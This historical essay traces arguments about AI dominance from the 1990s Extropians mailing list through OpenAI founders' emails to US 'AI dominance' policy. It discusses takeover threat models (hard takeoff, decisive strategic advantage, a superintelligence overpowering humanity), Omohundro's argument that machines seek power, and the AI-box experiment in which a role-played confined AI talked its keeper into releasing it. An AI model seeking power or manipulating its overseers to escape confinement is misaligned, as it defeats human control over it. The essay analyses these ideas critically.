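# Arguments about AI dominance, from 1990s online forums to today's AI strategy

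## Who argued about AI dominance online in the 1990s?

In the 1990s, a small group of technology enthusiasts argued about AI dominance on an email list called Extropians. They debated how much power would go to whoever first built a machine far more intelligent than people. On one view, the machine would improve itself, or supply its owner with inventions, so quickly that no rival could catch up, and the owner or the machine could then rule the world. On the opposing view, rivals copy new technology, inventors still need customers and suppliers, and no lead lasts long enough for conquest. AI laboratories, think tanks and governments now take positions on this in their strategy papers, using many of the arguments that the group worked through.

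### The Extropians

The list belonged to the Extropy Institute, a Californian organisation of transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits. Max More, an English philosopher, ran it from his apartment near Los Angeles. Ben Goertzel (2000), an AI researcher who had worked with one of the members, writes in *The Extropian Creed*, a critical portrait, that More and a friend started a magazine, *Extropy*, in 1988 with fifty copies. The email list followed in 1991. "Extropy" was meant as the opposite of entropy. More (1997) defined it in a membership leaflet, *Extropy Institute information*, as the extent of a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity for growth, among other qualities.

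The extropians were a small movement, but they wrote a great deal. Jim McClellan (1995), in *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*, reported about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people who followed the mailing list. In *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a volunteer who built a browser for the surviving messages counted some 130,000 of them from about 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. The same page has a list of notable members, taken from Wikipedia, which includes Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, Eric Drexler, the chief advocate of nanotechnology, and Hal Finney, Nick Szabo and Wei Dai, whose work on digital money preceded Bitcoin. Membership alone doesn't show how much each of them posted.

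Most Extropians were radical libertarians. Goertzel thought this set them apart from other technological optimists, and wrote that the vast majority of them wanted to abolish government totally or nearly so. More told McClellan that the oceans and the air would be better cared for if somebody owned them, and More's leaflet listed "centralized, coercive governance" alongside death among the things people wrongly take to be inevitable. People who trust markets over planners have reason both to expect and to hope that power will disperse, and it isn't always easy to tell from the Extropians' posts whether they were predicting this or hoping for it. Even so, some of the list's best-known writers came to expect a single winner.

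The members placed their technical hopes in molecular nanotechnology, uploading and AI. Molecular nanotechnology would use machines called assemblers to build almost any object atom by atom. Assemblers that could copy themselves could build a factory from a design, and the factory could make computers or weapons, with little need for existing industry. An upload is a human mind scanned and run as software. Uploading appealed to people who doubted that anyone would ever understand intelligence well enough to program it, because copying a brain in enough detail would not require understanding it. Once running, an upload could be sped up or duplicated. One member told McClellan that he imagined having multiple bodies and multiple copies of himself. The members' hopes for AI centered on superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best humans in practically every field.

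### The intelligence explosion and the singularity

The reasoning that tied these hopes to dominance came from the British statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1965. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine than its human makers could, that machine could design a better one still, and so on, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, and that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The steps of the argument are easy to accept, but they don't specify how fast the process would go. Each round could take ten years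 or an hour, a difference that matters greatly to anyone worried about dominance.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, predicted how fast this would happen and when. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) quoted Good's passage and explained the speed with an analogy. Natural selection tests solutions in the world, one generation at a time, while humans test them in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds running on faster hardware would bring a similar speedup, and Vinge thought the change might come "in the blink of an eye". He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the singularity, a word mathematicians use for a point where some regularity breaks down, because he believed that people living before it could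 not foresee what would follow. AI was one of several routes he described. Computer networks might also "wake up", people might merge closely with their machines, or biologists might improve the brain.

Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-level mind run very fast, such as an upload with a faster clock. "Strong superhumanity" is a mind of better quality. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a thousand years of dog thoughts would add up to any human insight. He also made a political argument that recurs in much of what governments now say about an AI race. All advances in automation, he argued, bring such a competitive advantage, economic or military, that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

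A hard takeoff is a passage from human-level AI to superintelligence that takes hours to months, and a soft takeoff is one that takes years to decades, though writers have drawn the line in different places. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, said that a hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours, with no obvious warning, and that in a soft one people might argue about when it began and ended. Both terms describe only speed. A later term, local takeoff, describes one project pulling far ahead of everyone else. In principle, a dozen laboratories could go through a hard takeoff in the same month, and none of them would necessarily end up in charge.

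A first-mover advantage is any benefit from developing a technology before others do, and most such benefits are modest. A decisive strategic advantage, by contrast, is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the whole world. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A lead can erode through copying, in which rivals learn to build the technology themselves, or through adoption, in which firms, states and households come to use it. A country may adopt a technology widely without being able to make it.

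### The discussion of September 1998

Robin Hanson, an economist then at the University of California, Berkeley, organized the best-documented exchange on these matters. He thought that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that nobody examined any one claim for long, so he focused the discussion on Vinge's views. He invited 34 people, including himself, to comment (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Thirteen wrote comments, Vinge replied to them, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join an open discussion on the Extropians list. An advance notice limited each comment to 1,500 words (Hanson 1998, *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*).

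Those who were invited but did not comment included Good, Minsky, Drexler, the roboticist Hans Moravec, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long. Three of the thirteen who did comment were novelists (Gregory Benford, David Brin and Damien Broderick), and most of the others were regulars of the transhumanist scene.

Six of the commentators matter most to the question of dominance. Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted the singularity as soon as possible and expected a self-improving AI to leave humanity behind almost at once. He turned nineteen in the first week of the discussion, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, thought that superintelligence and nanotechnology would each soon lead to the other, and suspected that the world would not have several competing powers afterwards. Hanson found little in the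 economics of growth to support a sudden explosion. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", because even a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of others. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, doubted that anyone would own what he called a dominant technology, one that gives its first owner practically unlimited power over all others. Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, called it highly questionable that AI would dominate every area of life in which human superiority had mattered.

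Sandberg worried that people who own a machine would use it against other people, while Nielsen worried that machines would take over from people in general. Both fears depend on how large a lead in intelligence can grow and how much it can achieve, but an argument against one may not apply to the other. For example, if many companies build superintelligence in the same year, no company rules the rest, but the machines might still displace everybody.

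Vinge's own position was looser than his reputation suggests. In a post to the list in mid-September, he claimed only that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for some years, and that progress after it would be harder to understand than progress before it. He then ranked the possible outcomes by how he would bet that day. A very hard takeoff, arising from large numbers of small networked processors, ranked first. Second was no singularity at all, because programmers never learn to manage the complexity of large software. Hanson was exasperated, having assumed that Vinge held a theory specific enough to test. He wrote, "O.K. Uncle", and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come with superhuman minds.

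Dominance was a side topic in the exchange. Vinge remarked that the most frequent criticism concerned his claim that superhumans would be unknowable, and much of the two weeks was spent on whether people would be to posthumans as goldfish are to people. The participants discussed who would hold power only in a few paragraphs by Sandberg, a parenthesis by Bostrom and some asides. Bostrom's idea of a singleton was familiar enough that Mitchell Porter, another of the thirteen, announced he had flipped a coin to establish that it was true.

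### The Singularitarian list

Some members wanted to bring about the singularity rather than just discuss it. During the September debate, a poster who called himself den Otter proposed watching the key technologies closely and getting rich by any effective means to set up a research facility for superintelligence. Porter responded by opening a separate list on minds and intelligence, according to a reply from den Otter (1998) in *Singularity mailing list*. A more consequential split came the next spring, when Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, announced a list for people interested in reaching the singularity "as fast as possible". He would approve each member personally and was looking for time, brains, influence or money, though he noted that brains were in oversupply relative to money. Members were to exchange advice and propose projects, and to leave philosophy, ethics and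 whether a given future was desirable in principle to the Extropians.

This list was due to launch on Sunday 11 April 1999, according to Yudkowsky's covering message of 5 April. On 9 April, in *Singularitarians policy*, he was still writing about what he would do once it had launched. Histories often date the list to March, and the *Timeline* gives 11 March. The error goes back to Yudkowsky's charter, which has "Sunday, March 11th", although that day was a Thursday. *LIST: the Gooies*, a post to the Extropians, parodied the list by inviting subscribers to hasten the "grey goo", the disaster in which self-copying nanomachines consume everything. But discussions on the new list led to the founding of the Singularity Institute, according to Goertzel, and some of these arguments reached a much wider audience through the institute.

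### What the archives can support

This record is thin and lopsided. In its early years the list was open only to paying members, who had to promise not to copy posts elsewhere, and no public archive from that time exists. Yudkowsky learned this from an older member in June 1999 and, in *Re: Nextropians*, compared the loss to the burning of the library of Alexandria. The copies that volunteers have put online begin in 1996, so nobody can use them to show who thought of an idea first, and the absence of an argument from them is only weak evidence that nobody made it.

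The surviving posts are informal. People wrote quickly, joked, and suggested scenarios they did not believe. On 18 September 1998, Hanson criticized in detail a passage by Yudkowsky about computers that speed up their own development, though he called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. Yudkowsky replied the same day that he had meant it only as an illustration. His posts ended with a standing disclaimer that he was not telling readers everything he thought he knew.

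The published version of the September discussion is also limited because Hanson, who took part in it, was its editor. He selected fifteen posts. Four are his own, more than anyone else's, and none is by Bostrom, More, Sandberg or Nielsen, so the main evidence of their views at that date is their short comments. I would not call the selection unfair, but it gives the most room to Hanson, the sceptical economist.

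The participants were also few, and they differed from the public and even from the engineers and officials who now make decisions about AI. They were mostly American, mostly libertarian, and had chosen to spend their evenings on this subject. *a double feature on the extropians*, based on a 2023 reading of the archive, describes a surprising amount of the present discussion of AI risk as already there in 1996. That is a fair impression, though anyone who searches 130,000 messages for forerunners of a later idea will probably find some. The archives are good evidence that people had made an argument by a certain date and of how others replied, but poor evidence of what most people on the list believed. Predictions made there deserve credit only once events bear them out.

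### Answered, dropped or borne out

We classify each objection to AI dominance from the 1990s as answered, dropped or borne out. An objection is answered if later argument or evidence has rebutted it, dropped if people stopped discussing it although nobody refuted it, and borne out if later evidence supports it. We judge the objections rather than the writers because most of the writers were right about some things and wrong about others.

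Sandberg's doubt about dominant technologies rested partly on a forecast that prior research, competing groups and early prototypes would surround any superintelligence. Anyone can check that forecast against the number of leading laboratories in December 2026 and how many months apart they are. More's claim that a superintelligence would have to work at the pace of slower organisations is harder to test, because today's systems may be slow to change the economy for reasons that would not hold back a much more capable one. If an objection is borne out for existing AI but remains open for superintelligence, the verdict should cover only existing AI. Of the three verdicts, "dropped" needs the most caution. It requires evidence that someone clearly made the objection, and then a search for replies in the later literature, because the argument may have continued under another name.

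## How did these arguments reach laboratories and governments?

A few dozen people carried these arguments from the Extropians list to the AI laboratories, and most of them left records. The route into government is harder to trace, because officials had their own reasons to fear losing a technological race. Showing influence requires a link between the earlier text and the later one: a citation, a shared author, a common funder, or a founder's account of what he had read. Similar wording is weak evidence, because people have thought of the central argument independently more than once.

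Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, quoted a clear 1966 example of the dominance argument in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, writing as lukeprog (2012). In it, an author named Cade argued that any major nation led by a superhuman machine would quickly rise to world domination. Cade thought this alone guaranteed that somebody would build one, "if not in the Western world, then elsewhere", and he expected the result to be a single authority over the whole Earth. In the same year D. F. Jones published *Colossus*, a novel in which the United States and the Soviet Union race to build such computers and one of the machines takes over. An official who now writes that a rival must not build such a machine first may have taken the idea from a forum or a novel, or may have thought of it independently.

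### From mailing lists to Oxford

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, and in 2001 he started another mailing list, SL4. The name stood for "shock level four", the top of his scale for how much strange technology a person could contemplate calmly. In *Superintelligence*, a long review of Bostrom's book of that name, Goertzel (2015) recalled that the institute's early supporters thought Yudkowsky might soon work out how to make a superintelligence reliably friendly to people, well before anyone else built an unfriendly one.

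In 2005 Bostrom became founding director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and Sandberg joined him the next year. From late 2006 the institute sponsored the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of its posts, and in 2008 they debated there whether one project could outpace the rest of the world. In 2009 Yudkowsky's posts became the core of a new site, LessWrong.

Influence is certain up to this point because the same people were writing in 1998 and a decade later. Of the six commentators of 1998 who matter most to the question of dominance, four (Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hanson and Sandberg) had ties to the blog or to the Oxford institute ten years later. Of the other two, More went on to run a cryonics organisation, and Nielsen worked on quantum computing and open science. Hanson still argued the economist's case against a sudden leap, but More, the main advocate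 of the point about slow human organisations, was absent from the places where the discussion continued.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in July 2014 and became a best-seller, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). The book made "decisive strategic advantage" a standard term. Goertzel granted that Bostrom had contributed many detailed ideas to it, but claimed that Yudkowsky had already stated all the big ones. At least one of the big ideas, the singleton, was Bostrom's own, and he was known for it on the Extropians list in 1998. Goertzel also had a stake in the matter, because he was trying to build human-level AI and disliked Bostrom's case for restricting such work.

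### DeepMind and OpenAI

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the AI company DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg had worked for Goertzel's software company about ten years earlier. Alton writes in *The end is nigh*, an article in *The Spectator*, that Yudkowsky helped introduce the founders to their first funder, Peter Thiel. Thiel, an investor, was already giving money to the Singularity Institute. The old circle therefore helped DeepMind get started, but this doesn't show whether its founders expected the first superintelligence to rule the world.

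Two of OpenAI's founders, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, publicly praised Bostrom's book. On 3 August 2014 Musk recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" (reproduced in Pasick (2014), *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*). Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, took up the subject early the next year in *Technology predictions* and two companion posts. He called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival and Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on it. He wrote that progress might look slow and then "go vertical", and that what happened with the first such machine seemed very important. He wanted regulators to require that the first machine detect any others under development and otherwise have no effect on the world, a rule that makes sense only if the first machine could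 greatly affect everyone else.

Altman's posts also contain smaller traces. He doubted that safeguards would hold, because people are the weak link, and referred readers to "the AI-in-a-box thought experiments". In the best-known 2002 experiment, Yudkowsky played a confined AI over text chat and persuaded a volunteer from SL4 to let it out. Altman thanked Muehlhauser, Holden Karnofsky and "especially" Dario Amodei for reading drafts. Karnofsky's foundation later funded OpenAI as well as Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's institutes, and Amodei now runs the AI company Anthropic. Altman also compared human brains with those of chimpanzees, as Yudkowsky often did, but that comparison is too obvious to count as evidence of influence.

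In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in human-level AI, had helped DeepMind get funding and "was critical in the decision to start openai". The newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) quotes the message and interprets it as a jab. That seems right, because Altman was crediting Yudkowsky with the launch of OpenAI, which Yudkowsky regards as a disaster for humanity's chances of survival. Altman's 2015 posts are better evidence because he was not teasing anyone in them.

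### The "AGI dictatorship" emails

Musk co-founded OpenAI in December 2015, left its board in 2018 and later sued the company, accusing it of abandoning its mission. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), so the court never settled which side had been faithful to the original plan. The lawsuit made public many of the founders' emails about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses people across most tasks. These emails are a good test case because the founders were writing privately to one another.

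The collection *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* begins with a message from Altman to Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman thought it almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world. Vinge had made nearly the same argument in 1993 and Cade in 1966, but Altman mentions neither. A month later he proposed a "distributed version of the future" as the safest one. A foundation would own the technology, and in doubtful cases five people, including him and Musk, would decide how to use it.

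The founders particularly feared DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. Musk first suggested the name "Freemind", to contrast with DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach" (The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026)). In February 2016 he wrote that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news, given "their one mind to rule the world philosophy". The emails show what Musk feared, but they are poor evidence about DeepMind. Nando de Freitas, who worked there and reported directly to Hassabis, called most of their claims about the company "absolute rubbish", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs OpenAI is beyond any HBO show*.

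At the launch, Musk described two schools of thought, one wanting many AIs and the other a small number, and sided with the first. Greg Brockman, another founder, explained why in March 2016: many agents of about the same ability could keep any one bad actor in check. OpenAI began with Bostrom's premise, that the first superintelligence might determine the future, and a remedy that More or Sandberg would have recognised. The premise came at least partly from Bostrom's book, since both Altman and Musk had recommended it. Nobody in the emails credits the Extropians with the remedy. In his draft of the launch announcement, Musk justified it "in the spirit of liberty", a value that people in Silicon Valley probably didn't need the Extropians' mailing list to teach them.

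The clearest case of influence came three weeks after OpenAI's launch. On 2 January 2016 an unnamed correspondent sent Musk a link to Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a critical post by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who had written for LessWrong for years. Musk forwarded it to his colleagues. Within an hour Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied that the article concerned "a hard takeoff scenario". He argued that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with a great deal of hardware. OpenAI should therefore become less open as it got closer to its goal, he wrote, although openness was useful for recruitment in the meantime. Musk replied "Yup". Vinge had used the term "hard takeoff" on the Extropians list in 1998, and Alexander's post brought it into OpenAI's discussion of what to publish. The post may only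 have confirmed an existing intention, however, since six weeks earlier Altman had planned bylaws that would require the board to approve the release of any dangerous technology.

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computers. They agreed to create a for-profit company, then quarrelled over who would control it. OpenAI (2024) published the central documents in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. Musk wanted to appoint four directors and to "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he wrote that this would change quickly. On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman told him that the structure gave him a path to absolute control over AGI, while OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They wrote that they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create such a dictatorship, and that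 it was therefore a bad idea to let Musk become a dictator if he chose. Musk broke off the talks nine minutes later.

OpenAI selected these emails to embarrass Musk, but the same message was an exhibit at the trial. Its writers were also bargaining over shares, and admitted in the email that the prospect of financial returns had been driving their decisions. Still, their fear of dictatorship was more than a bargaining tactic. A month earlier Shivon Zilis, the go-between, had recorded that their one non-negotiable demand was that no single person should have absolute control of AGI. The founders plainly believed that whoever controlled the first AGI might control much else. Their reading explains part of this belief, though the quarrel over who would be in charge is enough to explain the word "dictatorship".

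The emails also record a worry that the 1990s writers had mostly missed. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, warned Musk that open research might help Google "for free", because Google could easily copy any advance and apply it at a scale that OpenAI could not afford. Karpathy thus expected copying to help the largest company most, whereas writers on the Extropians list had seen it as a reason to expect power to spread.

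### Strategy papers and officials

Many people who wrote strategy papers from 2024 to 2026 came from these institutions. *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, urges the United States to stay ahead of China and opens a chapter with Good's passage on the ultraintelligent machine. Amodei, who had read Altman's drafts in 2015, proposed in an October 2024 essay that a coalition of democracies secure a lead in AI. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, with Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee. Each of these works can be traced to the earlier arguments through a shared author or a quotation.

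*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which proposes a form of deterrence, has three authors from more varied backgrounds. One, Dan Hendrycks, runs an AI safety organisation. Another, Eric Schmidt, formerly headed Google and chaired a US national commission on AI and security.

A few people familiar with the arguments went into government. Jason Matheny worked at Bostrom's institute before he directed a US intelligence research agency, founded a Washington think tank on emerging technology and advised the Biden White House. The British government appointed the investor Ian Hogarth to chair its AI taskforce in 2023, years after he had posted his notes on Bostrom's book (Hogarth, in *My notes on Superintelligence by Bostrom*). The points that stood out to him included expert surveys that gave even odds of human-level machines by 2040. These careers and notes show that officials knew the arguments,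 but not that the arguments decided any policy.

### Nuclear weapons, patents and China

Much of today's discussion of AI dominance would probably exist even if the Extropians had never met. Nuclear strategists had studied arms races, first strikes and the value of a temporary monopoly since the 1940s, when the United States was the only nuclear power for four years. Bostrom used that monopoly as a historical test case in his book, so some of the forums' ideas came from nuclear strategy. OpenAI's founders also drew on nuclear history. Altman wanted a Manhattan Project, and in January 2018 Brockman urged an outlook of "better red than dead", a slogan of the Cold War peace movement. He meant that OpenAI should lose a race rather than win it recklessly and destroy the world.

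Economists had been modelling patent races, in which the first inventor takes the whole prize, since the 1970s. Business people had a cruder version of the same idea. Shortly before his posts on machine intelligence, Altman advised start-up founders on the same blog that "someday you need to have a monopoly (in the Peter Thiel sense)". Someone who already thought this way about software companies could have concluded without Bostrom's help that being first at AI might matter.

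A newspaper article prompted OpenAI's leaders to discuss rivalry with China. On 21 July 2017, just after Beijing announced its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, Musk forwarded a *New York Times* report on the plan to Brockman and Sutskever. He wrote that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop" and that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and outlined a path from non-profit to for-profit to "Government project (when: ??)". Six weeks later Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. No official statement comes closer to the Extropians' question, but nothing suggests that Putin had read them.

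### "Dominance" in official texts

For years, officials in Washington preferred to speak of AI "leadership". Donald Trump used the word in the title of his executive order on AI in February 2019, and Joe Biden's administration kept it. On 23 January 2025, three days into his second term, Trump signed an order making it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The AI Action Plan, which the White House released on 23 July 2025, opens by claiming that the country is in a race "to achieve global dominance" in AI.

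US officials had also used the word "dominance" in other policy areas. The Joint Chiefs of Staff made "full spectrum dominance" a military aim in 1996, and Trump was promising "energy dominance" in 2017. The plan uses the word differently from the Extropians. It predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits, and it calls for American firms to export their chips and models to allies. This kind of dominance depends on foreign customers, whom the owner of Sandberg's dominant technology would not need.

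Two of the plan's three signatories, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, had worked with Thiel, the early funder of the Singularity Institute and DeepMind. But in August 2025 Sacks wrote on X that predictions of a rapid takeoff, in which one model improves itself and leaves the others behind, had turned out wrong. He wanted American dominance but did not believe the forums' theory of how dominance might come about. This evidence does not show that the official use of the word "dominance" came from the forums.

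The term AGI is better evidence of the forums' influence. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The physicist Mark Gubrud had used the term in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, but it spread through Goertzel, who adopted it at Legg's suggestion. The commission therefore got its goal from the small circle around the forums, though it wanted to hurry because of China.

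### What scholars have made of this history

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) divides the participants in the wider debate into transformationalists, who expect AI to change society profoundly, and skeptics, who doubt it. Fisher and Severini, both political scientists at Georgetown University, trace the transformationalists back to the Singularitarians and especially to Vinge. They find three mechanisms in Vinge's 1993 paper that later writers kept reusing: accelerating technology, an intelligence explosion, and people's desire to gain a competitive advantage before others do. They argue that the two camps differ mainly in their beliefs about history and technological change, and that technical expertise cannot settle these differences.

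Fisher and Severini also explain how the influence became hard to see. Bostrom set aside arguments by Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil that a singularity was approaching, and relied on surveys of experts, the same ones that impressed Hogarth. But about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences that the surveys' organisers had run, so Fisher and Severini suspect that Singularitarian expectations reappeared as survey data. Their suspicion is reasonable, although the makeup of the sample cannot show where respondents got their opinions.

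Their most important claim is that people who think AGI is inevitable feel immense pressure to be first, and that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Altman reasoned in almost exactly this way in his first email to Musk, arguing that nobody could stop AI, so somebody other than Google should build it. The study does not measure this effect, though, and Yudkowsky is a counterexample, since he expects AI to transform the world more completely than almost anyone else does and wants everyone to stop. To feel pressure to race, a person must also believe that others will not stop, as Altman did, and that the winner can control what it builds, which Yudkowsky came to deny.

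Other scholars have been more hostile. Fisher and Severini cite Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who argued in 2024 that the transhumanism behind much AI optimism is based less on science than on an ideology friendly to authoritarianism and eugenics. Tracing the arguments to this ideology can explain why certain people found them attractive, but it doesn't show whether they are correct.

### The reunion of January 2026

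On 9 January 2026, More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky held an online debate about the future of AI with Natasha Vita-More, a designer and another veteran of the Extropians list. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes the event based on the edited video. Its author belongs to the transhumanist camp and does not claim to be neutral.

Only Yudkowsky had changed his mind. In the 1990s he wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, but he now holds that if anyone builds it with present methods, everyone will die. He called his old project of friendly AI a failure because developers cannot inspect the inner workings of current models. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that broke it, and said he would consider the result a success if humanity survived, even if it involved a conventional war. More replied that ageing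 is already killing everyone and that AGI could help, so not building it would also lead to deaths. The others preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards to the perfect safety Yudkowsky demanded, and hoped that defensive technology would keep pace with threats.

Yudkowsky reversed only his belief that the makers of a superintelligence could make it friendly. In 1998 he expected a self-improving machine to leave humanity behind almost at once, and he still expects a superintelligence to overpower everyone. The debate also showed that memory is an unreliable guide to who influenced whom. Most readers know the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that destroys the world to make paperclips, from Bostrom. But when it came up, Sandberg and Yudkowsky each said that he might have invented it himself.

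## Why would the first to build superintelligence overpower everyone else?

The belief that a superintelligence would overpower everyone is older than the Extropians list, and at first it was as much about manufacturing as about intelligence. In *Engines of Creation*, the book that made nanotechnology widely known, Drexler (1986) argued that whoever first built assemblers would probably gain a "temporary but overwhelming military advantage". He called this first builder the leading force and presumed that a government, or group of governments, would control it.

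### Drexler's leading force

Part of the advantage would come from production, because self-copying assemblers multiply by doubling. Drexler imagined one that copies itself in a thousand seconds, so that after ten hours there would be more than 68 billion. A government with such machines and a weapon design could build as many of the weapons as its raw materials and energy allowed, while its rivals still depended on ordinary factories.

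The designs would come from AI. Electronic signals travel about a million times faster than nerve signals, so Drexler estimated that a machine built like a brain would think about a million times faster than a human. He described a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug that would draw fifteen megawatts and do a year of a human engineer's work every ten seconds. He acknowledged that the need to test designs could slow such a machine down, but argued that assemblers would build to exact specifications, making many tests unnecessary, and that nanomachines could build small apparatus in minutes and run a million experiments at once.

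Drexler argued that a state with assemblers and advanced AI could "seize and rule (or exterminate)" even a nation of dedicated resisters, whereas nuclear weapons can smash armies but cannot occupy territory or govern people. In the Cold War, a country could fall several years behind in technology and still keep a rough military balance, but with the new technologies, he wrote, "a lag of a single day could be fatal". He expected the leading force to use its strength to stop opponents from catching up. He wanted the democracies to keep the lead, use it to build defensive nanomachines, and threaten nobody.

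All this describes a world in which assemblers already work well. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, Hanson objected that Drexler had argued carefully that advanced nanotechnology was possible, but that his only reason to expect it suddenly was that a mature version could do many things quickly. Jet planes can circle the world quickly too, but engineers still took years to develop them. If the first assemblers are clumsy and improve over a decade, rivals will have clumsy assemblers of their own before anyone has good ones. *Policy and Prospects*, from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, includes a similar scenario. A Japanese government laboratory keeps its methods secret, but this "scarcely delays" the spread of the technology, and a French laboratory soon builds an assembler on somewhat different principles.

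### A mind that lives 2,700 years in a day

On 8 September 1998, early in the debate about Vinge, Bostrom (1998), in *Singularity*, compressed the case into a paragraph. His version did not require anyone to work out how to program a superintelligence. He called it the nanotech-uploading argument:

1. In the first half of the twenty-first century, engineers build a general assembler.
2. They use it to upload human beings and to build computers that can run the uploads very fast. Drexler had sketched a mechanical computer the size of a sugar cube with a million times the processing power of a brain.
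3. An upload that runs a million times faster than a person lives a million days in one day, which is about 2,700 years. (Bostrom wrote "more than two thousand".)
4. In that time the best human minds almost certainly design better computers. They control a laboratory that works at molecular speed, so they need not wait for people to carry out tests.
5. They build those computers, move into them, and build machines that collect more raw material.

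Bostrom thought all of this could take less than 24 hours. If the uploads then chose to, they could quickly turn the Earth into computers and into launch vehicles for self-copying space probes.

The conclusion depends more on the speed of physical experiments than on the million-fold speed of thought. An upload that waits an hour for somebody to run an experiment experiences a wait of 114 years. If thinking takes up 99 percent of a research programme and physical work the rest, speeding up only the thinking a million times makes the whole programme about 100 times faster. If physical work takes up 10 percent, the gain is tenfold. A century of research would take one year in the first case and ten in the second, which would be extraordinary but would give other people time to notice. Bostrom gets down to a day only by speeding up the physical work as well.

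He seems to have understood this. In his comment on Vinge, he wrote that even with superintelligence, nobody would turn the Earth into a giant computer in a few days without nanotechnology. He also wrote that without superintelligence, the difficulty of designing complex machines would delay the general use of nanotechnology by several years.

The post was about when the singularity would come, and Bostrom did not discuss who would own the uploads. To conclude that their owner would dominate, one must also assume that no rival has an assembler at the time or gets one within days. If that holds, a rival one week behind would face opponents with about 19,000 extra years of thought.

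*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) argued that AI had to arrive before nanotechnology, preferably by 2005 and by 2010 at the latest. Yudkowsky considered nanotechnology the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. The plan would succeed if it produced at least one greater-than-human mind "with enough power to prevent catastrophe". It therefore depended on the first mover's power, which Drexler had treated as a danger to manage.

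### Doubts about intelligence and power

Nielsen questioned whether intelligence brings power. In his 1998 comment, he called the forecast of all-round AI dominance the "Dominant AI Hypothesis" and thought that Vinge had assumed it. Very intelligent beings, he wrote, may have neither the inclination nor the capacity to run other people's lives; the physicist Richard Feynman, for example, never ran for President. They may also have little to compete with us over. Humans and bacteria each count as the dominant species on Earth under some definitions, and superintelligent machines might likewise settle in a niche that people hardly use. Much of human life would then go on as before, and people might harness the machines as they have harnessed the *Penicillium* fungus.

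One objection is that a superintelligence might have no inclination to dominate. Later writers had a good reply. Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2008 that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so a machine may seek power even if it has no desire to rule. This applies best to machines that pursue a goal without limit, and nobody has shown that every superintelligence would do that. The objection that machines would occupy a different niche from people is weaker, because machines need land, energy and materials that people also want, and people kill bacteria that get in their way. Both objections also matter less if a government or company directs the machine, because the machine could then serve its owner's ambition. The doubt about whether a superintelligence would have the capacity to overpower everyone else is harder to dismiss.

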